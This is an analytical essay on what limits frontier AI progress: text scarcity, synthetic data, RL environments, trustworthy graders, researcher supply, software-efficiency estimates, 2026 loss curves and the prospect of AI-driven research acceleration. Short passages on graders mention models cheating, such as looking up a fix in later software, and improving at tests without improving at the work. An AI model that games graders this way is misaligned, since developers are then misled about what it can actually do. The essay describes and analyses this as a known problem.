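Worries about data began with pretraining, because each larger model has needed more text. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) revised the date to between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the middle estimate. In the meantime, researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could train models better than curated books and papers, and that developers could train a model on the same text several times with little loss.

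Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of web text by multiplying the roughly 250 billion pages in Google's index by the average amount of text on a page, which gave about 510 trillion tokens. They judged 10% to 40% of it good enough to use and allowed for training on it repeatedly to multiply its value by up to five. This left the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens, with an uncertainty range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The largest training sets at the time held about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year, fast enough to reach 300 trillion in four years. A training run that used the whole stock efficiently would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, over a hundred times as much as 100,000 H100s can do in 100 days. Developers would run out of text sooner if they trained smaller models on more of it to reduce running costs, as many do.

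By early 2025, some people in the industry thought AI had reached the limit of available training data. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, spoke of "peak data", and Elon Musk said that AI had exhausted all human data, as OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* recounts. GPT-4.5, which disappointed many people, seemed to support them, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But overall progress did not slow. On Epoch AI's capability index, the best models have gained 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while non-reasoning models have gained 6. In 2026 pretraining loss also began to fall faster, although outsiders do not know how much new text contributed. The research group Forethought judges in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that limited data is already somewhat reducing the gains from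 larger pretraining runs, and that reinforcement learning made up for this in 2025.

### What developers train on instead

The simplest remedy is to reuse the same text. In experiments that Villalobos and colleagues cite, repeating text or adding computer code made up for the loss of up to three quarters of the original text. Each additional pass uses as much compute as the first but brings less benefit. A developer can also train a larger model on the same text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could be equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in compute before the gains level off.

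Models can also write new training text, known as synthetic data. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues considered it reliable only in narrow fields such as mathematics and coding, but its use has since spread. For example, Arcee trained its 2025 model Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens, more than 8 trillion of them synthetic. Vintage Data's *Synthetic pretraining* says that with such methods "data is compute". If the writing model and the new model are the same size, writing a token takes a third as much compute as training on it, so generating three drafts and keeping one takes as much compute as training on the draft that is kept. Human text remains useful, because models trained only on synthetic text often do worse than models trained on a mixture of synthetic and human text.

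Developers pay experts to create training data for skills that nobody has recorded. OpenAI has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models as examples for its AI. Scale AI, long one of the largest suppliers of human-made training data, had revenue of over $1.4 billion in 2024, according to SemiAnalysis.

Developers also buy simulated workplaces, called environments, for reinforcement learning. One might be a copy of Excel with a task, such as summarizing revenue by region, and a grader that compares the result with a correct table. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories, found that a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost about $300,000. Mechanize, which builds environments, estimates that a developer then spends about $2,400 on compute to train a model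 on each task, so a bad task can waste more money than it cost. A model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes, so buyers want at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. They also want graders that don't reward cheating, such as looking up the fix in a later version of the software.

Quality control seems to be a bigger obstacle to making more environments than money is. The people Barber and Denain interviewed complained about it more, since contractors may cut corners and a grader takes many revisions to get right. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, which is little compared with the $19 billion that OpenAI was expected to spend on research and development compute in 2026.

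Developers can largely make up for a shortage of data by using more compute, so the shortage raises demand for chips. With more chips, they can train larger models, make repeated passes over the same data, generate more synthetic text and have models attempt each task more times. More chips cannot replace the experts or produce a trustworthy grader unless AI models become good enough to do that work.

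### Reliable feedback as the scarce input

In *The Goodhart Singularity* (May 2026), Tom Reed thinks the lack of trustworthy graders will hold back AI in most fields. In Reed's view, models become good at what they can practice, and practice requires some way of telling whether an attempt succeeded. In coding, a computer can check an attempt by running the program, and the internet is full of actual code. For most other work, the internet has only descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

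Many forecasters expect that once AI can do AI research, it will quickly become superhuman at everything else. Reed doubts this because AI researchers confined to a data center could not tell whether their latest model had become better at designing drones for Ukraine or winning an election. They would have to rely on tests, and a model can improve at a test without improving at the work. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. On SWE-Bench, a coding test, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Reed thinks simulation would not solve the problem because some information, such as what customers prefer, does not exist until someone offers them a product. If he is right, superintelligence in most fields will require slow and expensive use of AI in the real economy,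 even if developers buy more chips.

Forethought answers this kind of argument by distinguishing a trained model from the method used to train it. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but AlphaZero's training method produced networks that mastered both games. AI researchers could use digital tasks to develop a method that learns from as few examples as a person needs, then apply it to other work. A thousand people in an occupation could provide about 300 years of experience by recording themselves for four months.

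The two sides disagree about whether a method tuned on tasks a computer can check would also work on tasks it can't. One precedent Forethought cites is the human brain, which evolved for life on the savanna but can learn string theory. The brain shows that such a method is possible, but not that developers will find one soon, and today's models still need far more examples than people do. Forethought accepts that missing data might significantly delay the automation of AI research itself, because there is little record of how good researchers decide what to try.

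Results in mathematics fit Reed's account. The program Lean can check every step of a formal proof, so a model can practice without a human judge. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient computation that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs came with Lean versions. Since no human had solved the problem, the models could not have copied the answer.

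Progress on the Remote Labor Index is harder for Reed to explain. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Such projects have no equivalent of Lean to check them, so AI can improve quickly at work that is hard to check. But over the same period developers were selling their models to businesses and buying practice tasks based on office work, the kind of contact with the economy that Reed considers necessary. A similar gain in an occupation where developers had neither customers nor practice tasks would be stronger evidence against him.

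Test scores also remain an imperfect guide to performance at work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that led its capability index, on tasks from its own work. None met its standard for employees, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

### How many people can advance the frontier

Developers often name a model's contributors, which allows a rough count of researchers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, added up the contributors to six models, from 168 for China's Kimi K2 to 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, and got 2,708. Allowing for companies that publish too little detail, they estimated that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom probably only hundreds are critical. David Luan, who led Amazon's AGI laboratory, said in 2025 that he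 would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant compute budget to develop a frontier model. A recruiter in 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* estimates that 200 people in China can lead large-scale pretraining. Using a broader definition, Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the researchers relevant to frontier AI.

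The numbers are smaller partly because compute is scarce. Only a few companies have clusters of ten thousand chips or more, so few people ever learn to run training on that scale. In ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026), another recruiter says that only about a dozen Chinese companies can keep spending heavily on pretraining.

Pay has risen accordingly. OpenAI's stock awards average $1.5 million per employee, according to Fore's *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (2026). IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026) reports that average pay including stock at OpenAI's London subsidiary rose from £1.1 million to £2.3 million in 2025. Meta offered some researchers up to hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025 (*Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*).

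High pay shows that good researchers are scarce, but not that they are the binding constraint. Part of their value comes from the cost of compute. 智能涌现 reports that one full experiment on a large model can use tens of millions of yuan of compute, so a researcher who prevents a single failure can save enough to cover several years of their pay.

Compute also takes more of the budget. OpenAI has about 4,000 employees, according to Entrepreneur's *Here's How Much Money OpenAI Employees Make*, so its stock awards come to roughly $6 billion a year, less than a third of the $19 billion expected for research and development compute. A company that wants the fastest progress for its money will shift spending between compute and staff until an extra dollar speeds progress equally in either. At that point, a 10% increase in the input it spends more on speeds progress more. By this reasoning, compute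 constrains OpenAI more than staff does. The comparison is crude because the stock figure covers all employees and excludes salaries, and because no company can buy unlimited chips or hire unlimited researchers at the going price.

### Know-how that moves with people

Much of what a good researcher knows is not written down. This knowledge, which researchers call the recipe, covers how large to make a model, how to mix the data, and which tricks keep training on course. After Zhou Chang, who had worked on image, video and text pretraining at Alibaba, moved to ByteDance in 2024, he quickly helped it make advances that became the basis of its video model Seedance, according to 智能涌现. Some candidates describe their team's methods in job interviews. These accounts come largely from recruiters and industry insiders, who may have reason to exaggerate what one hire can do.

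There is better evidence that people move often. *AI人才天价薪酬背后* (宁明亮, 2026) cites data showing that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. The median researcher at Anthropic had been there for 0.8 years, although fast hiring alone would make that figure low. Of nearly 70 specialists who left ByteDance's main model team in a year, about 30 joined Tencent. Lilian Weng left the start-up Thinking Machines Lab on July 27, 2026, and two days later reports said that she would lead OpenAI's research on self-improving AI (新智元, *Anthropic CEO急了*, 2026).

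Followers who learn the leaders' methods in this way should be able to use a larger share of their research compute for final training runs. Epoch AI looked for this pattern at two Chinese developers and found it at MiniMax but not at Z.ai, which is too little evidence to confirm or reject the prediction.

Missing know-how probably causes a rival company a delay that it can shorten by paying to recruit the leader's researchers. A rival state may find it harder to recruit them and would have to rely more on publications, returning emigrants and espionage. A small group cannot match the pay, although Magic's efficient pretraining suggests that a capable small team can work out some of the methods itself.

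### How far AI replaces researchers

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's business plan is to have AI build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. That was still a plan in October 2026. Scher wrote in June that humans remained important in AI research, though he expected the balance to shift substantially within several years. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would hire more slowly because AI let it do more with fewer people, but OpenAI has continued to grow.

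The competition for researchers suggests that AI still complements the best researchers more than it replaces them. Coding is the easiest part of their work to automate because training data is plentiful and a computer can test the result. Choosing which ideas to test in a large experiment is harder to automate. As AI takes over more of the work, a developer can add research labor by running more copies of a model, which also takes compute.

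### Which developers each shortage holds back

The supply of public text does not currently limit the leader or its followers. The leader can use compute to make that text go further, and a follower can also train on the leader's outputs.

A lack of reliable feedback probably limits the leader in fields where success is slow or costly to judge, such as running a company. In mathematics and coding, compute is more likely to be the limit. Followers have less need to collect their own feedback while they can copy a leader that already has it. A state might even have an advantage in gathering feedback if it could persuade its industries to share records of their work, which Reed considers more valuable than their owners realize.

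If OpenAI's spending is a fair guide, skilled people are less of a constraint than compute for the leading developer. A rich rival company can hire them. A small group, or a state with few experienced researchers, could be limited as much by a lack of people as by a lack of chips. Export controls could make the shortage of people worse over time, because engineers learn to run large clusters by working on them.

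## How software progress reduces the compute needed

A developer that cannot get more chips can still improve its models with better algorithms or data, so how long a chip shortage can hold back a follower depends on how fast software improves. At 40% utilization, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes 80,000 H100s about 36 days. If software progress cuts the compute needed for the same capability to a third every year, then four years later about 1,000 H100s could match the result in the same time. If it cuts the compute needed to a tenth every year, eight H100s could do it, which fit in a single server. Published estimates of the rate include both figures.

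### How researchers measure the rate

Most estimates of software progress rely on the training compute, measured capability and release date of existing models. Developers often keep their training compute secret. Few measures of capability cover many years, because the best models soon get nearly full marks on most tests.

One method tracks the least training compute used to reach a fixed level of capability. If that minimum falls from C₁ to C₂ over t years, the annual rate is (C₁/C₂)^(1/t). A fall from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP in two years gives a rate of about 3.2x a year. Only a handful of models reach any given level, so a single pair can distort the result. In an extreme case given by Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. The formula gives a rate of 5^12, or about 244 million times a year, even though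 the gap reflects only that two companies used different amounts of compute to train similar models.

The other method fits a formula to all the models at once. A simple version takes the scaling law L = E + A/C^a and multiplies compute by an efficiency factor that grows with time:

L = E + A/(C × g^t)^a

Here t is the number of years since a starting date and g is the annual rate of software progress. Researchers find the value of g that best fits the recorded losses. This method uses more of the data, but it assumes that all developers have equally good software on any given date. The developers with the most compute may also have the best methods, and the formula cannot fully separate the effects of the two. Parker Whitfill, who has made his own estimate, argues that the true growth rate could be as low as one-ninth of the rate found by one well-known study of this kind.

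### The estimates and their error bars

That study, by Anson Ho and colleagues in 2024, found that the compute needed to reach a given pretraining loss fell by a factor of about three each year. Further estimates came in 2025 from Scher, from Ho's team, and from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. In 2026, Ho reviewed all these estimates for Epoch AI and added his own judgment.

| Estimate | Reduction in compute per year | Interval | Method |
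|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3x | 1.5x to 64x (95%) | Both methods, pretraining only |
| Scher, 2025 | 20x (median of calculations: 16x) | 2x to 200x (80%) | Fixed capability level |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main result | 6x | 2x to 50x (95%, across model families) | Statistical model |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, simpler regression | 20x | 7x to 40x (95%) | Statistical model |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct observation | 10x | 2x to 400x (range of results) | Comparison of models |
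| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3x | 2x to 40x (95%) | Statistical model |
| Ho's judgment, 2026 | 10x | 2x to 50x (80%) | Weighing the evidence, all training stages |

The intervals matter more than the central figures. After four years, the 80,000-chip run in the example would still need 5,000 H100s if progress were 2x a year, but a laptop could do it if progress were 50x a year.

The studies also mostly describe pretraining, because developers publish very little about the compute they spend on later stages. Only scattered figures exist for those stages. One 2023 study credited individual techniques with gains of 5x to 30x, and another found that early reasoning models brought a gain of about tenfold on science and mathematics tests. Developers can also tune models to do well on well-known tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

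Ho still thinks the compute needed probably falls severalfold each year, since different methods all give similar rates. A simple comparison also implies a rate of 2x to 5x a year. OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

If efficiency improves 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years after GPT-2, should be about a million times as efficient. The two models differ in many details, but none of the differences seems large enough to explain that gain. Either the gains come from something other than new algorithms, or a few algorithms contribute a disproportionate share of them.

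### Innovations that work better at larger scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions had produced the gains. Ho's 2024 study implied that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues began with ablation experiments, which remove or replace one part of a model and measure how much more compute it needs to reach the same loss. They used a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Most parts gave less than a twofold gain. All the changes they tested, including the switch from an older design, together gave a gain of 7.9x. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7x, so the improvements partly overlap. Even after adding estimates from other research, the team could explain less than a hundredfold gain on small models.

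The team then tested whether some inventions become more valuable as training runs grow by comparing the Transformer with the LSTM, a common design for language models before 2017. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, while a Transformer can look back at each earlier token directly. The researchers trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformer and 20.5 million for the LSTM. The Transformer's loss fell faster as compute increased. According to Epoch AI's account, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The paper's current text has slightly different figures, 7.9x and 29x, for two fixed levels of loss.

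Between Epoch AI's two points, compute rises 30-fold and the Transformer's advantage grows about fourfold. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the advantage by about 2.6. If that rate held from 10^15 to 10^23 FLOP, the advantage would reach about 14,000x. Epoch AI extrapolated from the fitted curves and got over 20,000x.

The Transformer is a scale-dependent innovation, meaning that its advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, so software progress depends partly on growth in compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, the Transformer's advantage would grow about 1.8-fold a year even if nobody had invented anything after 2017. A researcher would record this as steady software progress if they compared each year's models with an LSTM, but would record no progress if they compared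 them with an early Transformer.

The other scale-dependent change the team identified was a correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020 Kaplan, now at Anthropic, and colleagues published a formula that led developers to use most of their additional compute for larger models and too little for more text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found, with a model named Chinchilla, that the number of parameters and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. The mistake wasted almost no compute in small runs, where the two formulas agree, and more in large ones.

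In its current text, the paper extrapolates to a total gain of 3,360x over the LSTM between 2017 and 2023. The switch to the Transformer accounts for 352x and the Chinchilla correction for 3.7x, leaving only about 2.6x for everything else. If this is right, a follower limited to small training runs gets much less from software progress than the published rates imply. It can use the same algorithms as the leader, but their largest benefits appear only in runs larger than it can carry out. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has favored the developers with the most compute.

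The extrapolation is very weak support for such an important claim. The LSTM runs stayed below 10^17 FLOP, so the figure for 10^23 comes from extending a fitted line across six orders of magnitude. Small errors in the slope compound over that distance. If each tenfold step multiplied the advantage by 2.2 instead of 2.6, the result at 10^23 would be about 3,500x, a quarter as much. The line could also bend at scales the study didn't test. Gundlach told Ho that the project was short of compute, which is why the experiments were so small.

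*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with a somewhat larger model of 165 million parameters. Three improvements that help at any scale gave a combined gain of 3.5x. Drawing on other studies, the paper put the gain from the Transformer at 10x to 50x in large runs. It also describes how researchers can overlook an idea that helps mainly at large scale. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory that a Transformer needs, seemed to bring little benefit in 2019 because researchers tested it mainly on small models that had memory to spare. It became important when models grew. A developer with few chips may therefore have trouble recognizing and using some of the best ideas.

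Scale dependence cannot be the whole explanation. Ho points out that models improved a great deal in the year before his review, even though training compute grew little. He thinks data is the most likely cause of that improvement.

### Better data as the main source of gains

Early language models learned from raw web pages. Developers now filter the pages, choose the mixture of subjects and add synthetic text aimed at the skills they want models to learn. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that these changes to training data account for most of what people call algorithmic progress. Ho adds that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, which fits this view.

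Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much better training data and better recipes for building models each reduced the compute needed. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published recipe and a public collection of training text. For 2019, they used the GPT-2 recipe and about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025, the collections drew on the whole web, and their makers trained separate programs to pick out the most useful pages. Patel and Han trained models on combinations of old and new recipes and text, using up to 10^19 FLOP for each, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Six years of improvements in data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, while improvements in recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so a developer could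 get most of the benefit of newer data even with an old recipe.

Patel and Han doubt that the ratio holds for the largest models. A small model has little capacity, so the quality of its training text matters a lot, whereas a large one can train on a lot of mediocre text and still learn from the good parts. Strict filtering can even hurt a large model because it leaves so little text that the developer must repeat it dozens of times. They also think compute efficiency is the wrong measure of much research on model design, because many inventions kept very large training runs from failing or running out of memory. Such inventions show almost no benefit in an experiment at 10^19 FLOP, although runs at 10^26 FLOP might be impossible without them.

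The falling cost of training a model like GPT-2 provides another rough check. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train the original in 2019. Seven years later, the programmer Andrej Karpathy matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about a 600th of the cost. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) suggests that the drop might break down into 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from code that makes fuller use of the chips, and 8x from better data. These four figures are guesses by a writer who has never trained a language model, though the total drop is documented.

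The same essay gives a reason to distrust higher figures from inside the companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that better methods were worth about 4x a year, but some of that may be double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the larger cluster is harder to coordinate, so utilization drops from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then restore it to 60%. They could fairly call this a 1.5x improvement, but an outsider who had already counted the new chips at 60% utilization would count the gain twice by including this improvement as well.

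Engineers can achieve large gains on a fixed task. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible, 82 successive improvements made training 33 times as fast, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Two of the most active contributors said they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. The contest measures time rather than FLOP, so a faster run does not necessarily use less compute. In 2024, one entrant gained 9% just by installing a newer version of a standard software library.

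Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one, can also look like software progress. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and took 3% of the compute to train. Researchers usually count only the compute used to train the smaller model, so they record a gain of more than thirtyfold that depends on someone else having trained the larger one. Distillation cannot explain all of the measured progress, since some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress.

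The experiments point to slower progress than the records of released models do. Patel and Han's two factors multiply to 44x over six years, or 1.9x a year. Karpathy's saving, excluding the part due to cheaper hardware, also comes to about 1.9x a year. Epoch AI converts Gundlach and colleagues' results at 10^23 FLOP into 2.23x a year. All three are near the bottom of Ho's interval of 2x to 50x. The experiments used public methods and left out reinforcement learning, so they probably understate what the leading companies have achieved. They are a better guide to what a small group could do with published methods and no help from a stronger model.

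### The loss records that OpenAI and Anthropic published

Until November 2026, outsiders had to infer pretraining progress at the leading companies from test scores. Pachocki then published the losses of 13 OpenAI models. Cotra and Denain, working with Cunningham, fitted a trend in which the loss fell by 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward. The fit leaves out OpenAI's newest internal model, which has an even lower loss.

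According to the scaling law, the yearly fall in loss equals a × (L − E) × the yearly growth in the logarithm of effective compute. L − E shrinks as models improve, so steady growth in effective compute should produce ever smaller falls. For the loss to fall seven times as fast, the logarithm of effective compute would have to grow more than seven times as fast. If effective compute had been growing fourfold a year, it would now have to grow by a factor of more than 4^7, or about 16,000, each year. A new scale-dependent method could reduce that figure by raising the exponent a, but it is still too large to be believable as a lasting trend, so progress in the slow years probably understates what OpenAI could have done.

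OpenAI's chart also leaves out training compute, as Raschka noted with regret. Without that figure, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall came from better software and how much from larger training runs.

On December 4, Kaplan responded with Anthropic's own curve. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 listed the curve's values in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), along with scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index. The article dates Fable 5.2 to September, but Anthropic announced its release in November.

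| Anthropic model | Date | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
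| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies use different test data and may divide it into tokens differently, so their losses are not directly comparable, and percentage changes are a fairer measure. Anthropic's loss fell by about 7% a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview. From April to November 2026 it fell at an annual rate of about 9% among released models, or 17% if the November internal model is the end point. OpenAI's loss fell by roughly 2% a year before February 2026 and 18% a year after.

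By this rough calculation, pretraining at the two companies may recently have advanced at a similar pace. OpenAI's speed-up looks much larger mainly because its earlier progress was slow. The 17% figure may be too high because it comes from comparing an internal model with one that Anthropic had already released. Seven months is also a short period from which to calculate an annual rate.

Anthropic's numbers also confirm that loss doesn't measure a large part of software progress. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 10.5 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though both had the same loss. 机器之心 reports that METR, an evaluation group, found no comparable speed-up in the capability scores of OpenAI's models when their loss began to fall faster.

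### Why pretraining sped up in 2026

One possible explanation is that OpenAI had put off improvements to pretraining and then made many of them at once. From late 2024, reinforcement learning offered faster gains, and it made sense to apply it to base models that were cheap to run. OpenAI could already reach a lower loss by using more compute, as it did with GPT-4.5, which had a loss of 0.876 in early 2025. But the reasoning model o3, which came out soon afterward, had a loss of 0.902, almost the same as GPT-4o's. Mowshowitz says pretraining progress resumed with GPT-5.3. If OpenAI was catching up on postponed work, the steep fall should level off once that work is done.

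Another explanation is that AI has begun to speed up the research. The best support for this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), written with access to Anthropic's internal data. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main finding was that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of it had more than one plausible interpretation.

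The blogger nostalgebraist offers one such interpretation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024. Progress on Epoch AI's capability index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited that speedup to AI assistants, which were not yet good enough to help much. Progress in Anthropic's models did not speed up in 2024 but roughly doubled in speed in late 2025. Each company thus sped up once, and Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports the claim about 2024. Three of its four measures of capability sped up when reasoning models arrived, and the trend for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming tasks that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no change.

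Reinforcement learning could explain the faster rise in Anthropic's test scores, but not the fall in pretraining loss, because developers measure that loss before reinforcement learning begins. Help from AI could explain both. Much of the work on data consists of trying a filter or a mixture, training a small model and checking the result, and AI agents can repeat these steps many times. Pachocki expects such help to grow. According to overfeed.news, he wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. This does not settle whether AI could keep up that pace without more chips.

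Part of the speed-up could also be a measurement artifact. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has raised this concern about OpenAI's chart, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. The company also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer that produces fewer, longer tokens makes each one harder to predict, so the loss per token can rise even if the model is no worse. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the chart understates the progress between those two models, which makes the slow period look slower than it was. The choice of test data also matters, because a model trained on more code will get better at predicting code whether or not it improves at anything else.

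None of these problems would easily produce a steep fall in 2026 by itself, and Anthropic's separate measurements also show a fall. Postponed work most plausibly explains much of the sevenfold jump at OpenAI, because the jump depends so heavily on the flat years before it. AI help may well have contributed to the recent pace at both companies, but the published data cannot show how much. A few more quarters of data would make this clearer, since a backlog runs out while help from improving AI should continue.

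### How little compute some leading models took

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took much less. 100,000 H100s can do more than three times that much computation in 100 days, so larger training runs are unlikely to be the main reason for Anthropic's progress. Kaplan says that algorithms have improved so rapidly that they now account for most of the growth in capability. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one run, the size at which several US laws begin to apply.

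This is stronger evidence for software progress than any of the estimates in the first table, because it comes from a company that knows both its compute and its results. It also counts against the strictest version of the scale-dependence argument, in which large gains require ever larger runs. But Anthropic still used a lot of compute overall to make these models. Epoch AI estimates that it was using at least a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in about three days. The rest of its research compute went to other work, including, according to Kaplan, experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

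Compute can remain the leader's binding constraint even when its final training runs stop growing, because it needs chips to find the next improvement. A follower that obtained the same methods and data would need far fewer chips. With 30,000 H100s, it could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in a little over three months.

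## Whether AI-run research can outpace a fixed supply of compute

Improving AI software takes researchers as well as chips, and AI has begun to do some of the researchers' work. If AI could supply almost unlimited research labor, a leading developer might improve its models faster and faster without buying more chips. Forecasters call this possibility a software intelligence explosion. If it happened, a fixed stock of compute would no longer limit progress much, and a government could not count on stopping a developer by cutting off new chips.

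### The feedback loop and the compute objection

A better model can do more of the research on its successor. That research produces better algorithms and data, which make the next model more capable and let the same chips run more copies of it. Those copies then do still more research. But ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Progress keeps accelerating only if the supply of AI labor grows faster than the work needed for each new improvement.

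Suppose AI does all of a developer's research and takes 12 months to double the efficiency of its software. The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, they finish the second in nine months and the third in under seven. Each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, so in theory infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, though physical limits would eventually stop them. If each doubling took three times as much work as the last, the second would take 18 months and the third 27.

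The returns to software research are the number of times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research done doubles. Progress accelerates if the returns are above 1. They are about 1.7 in the accelerating example and 0.6 in the slowing one. Tom Davidson judges in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the actual returns look comfortably high enough for progress to accelerate, if a shortage of compute does not limit research.

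That condition is the argument's weak point, because researchers can rarely tell whether an idea works without testing it, and testing takes compute. AI could design better experiments, but once it was making the best possible use of the available chips, adding more AI researchers would achieve little. Even a mild dependence on compute can prevent an explosion. If research depends equally on labor and experiments, doubling labor alone multiplies output by the square root of 2, or about 1.4. In the accelerating example, the second doubling of efficiency would then take almost 13 months instead of nine.

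### How much labor can do with a fixed stock of chips

Economists have a standard formula for combining two inputs, which both sides of this debate use:

Y = [a × L^r + (1 − a) × K^r]^(1/r)

Here Y is the speed of software progress, L is research labor, K is experiment compute and a is the weight given to labor. Y, L and K all equal 1 today. The parameter r determines how easily one input can replace the other, with an elasticity of substitution of 1/(1 − r). If r is negative, L^r shrinks toward zero as labor grows, so the compute term sets a maximum speed. With a = 0.5 and K = 1, that maximum is 0.5^(1/r). For r = −0.5, it is 0.5^(−2), or 4 times today's speed.

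| r | Elasticity of substitution | Speed with 10 times the labor | Speed with 1,000 times the labor | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3x | 3.8x | 4x |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4x | 4.9x | 5.7x |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8x | 10x | 32x |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2x | 32x | None |

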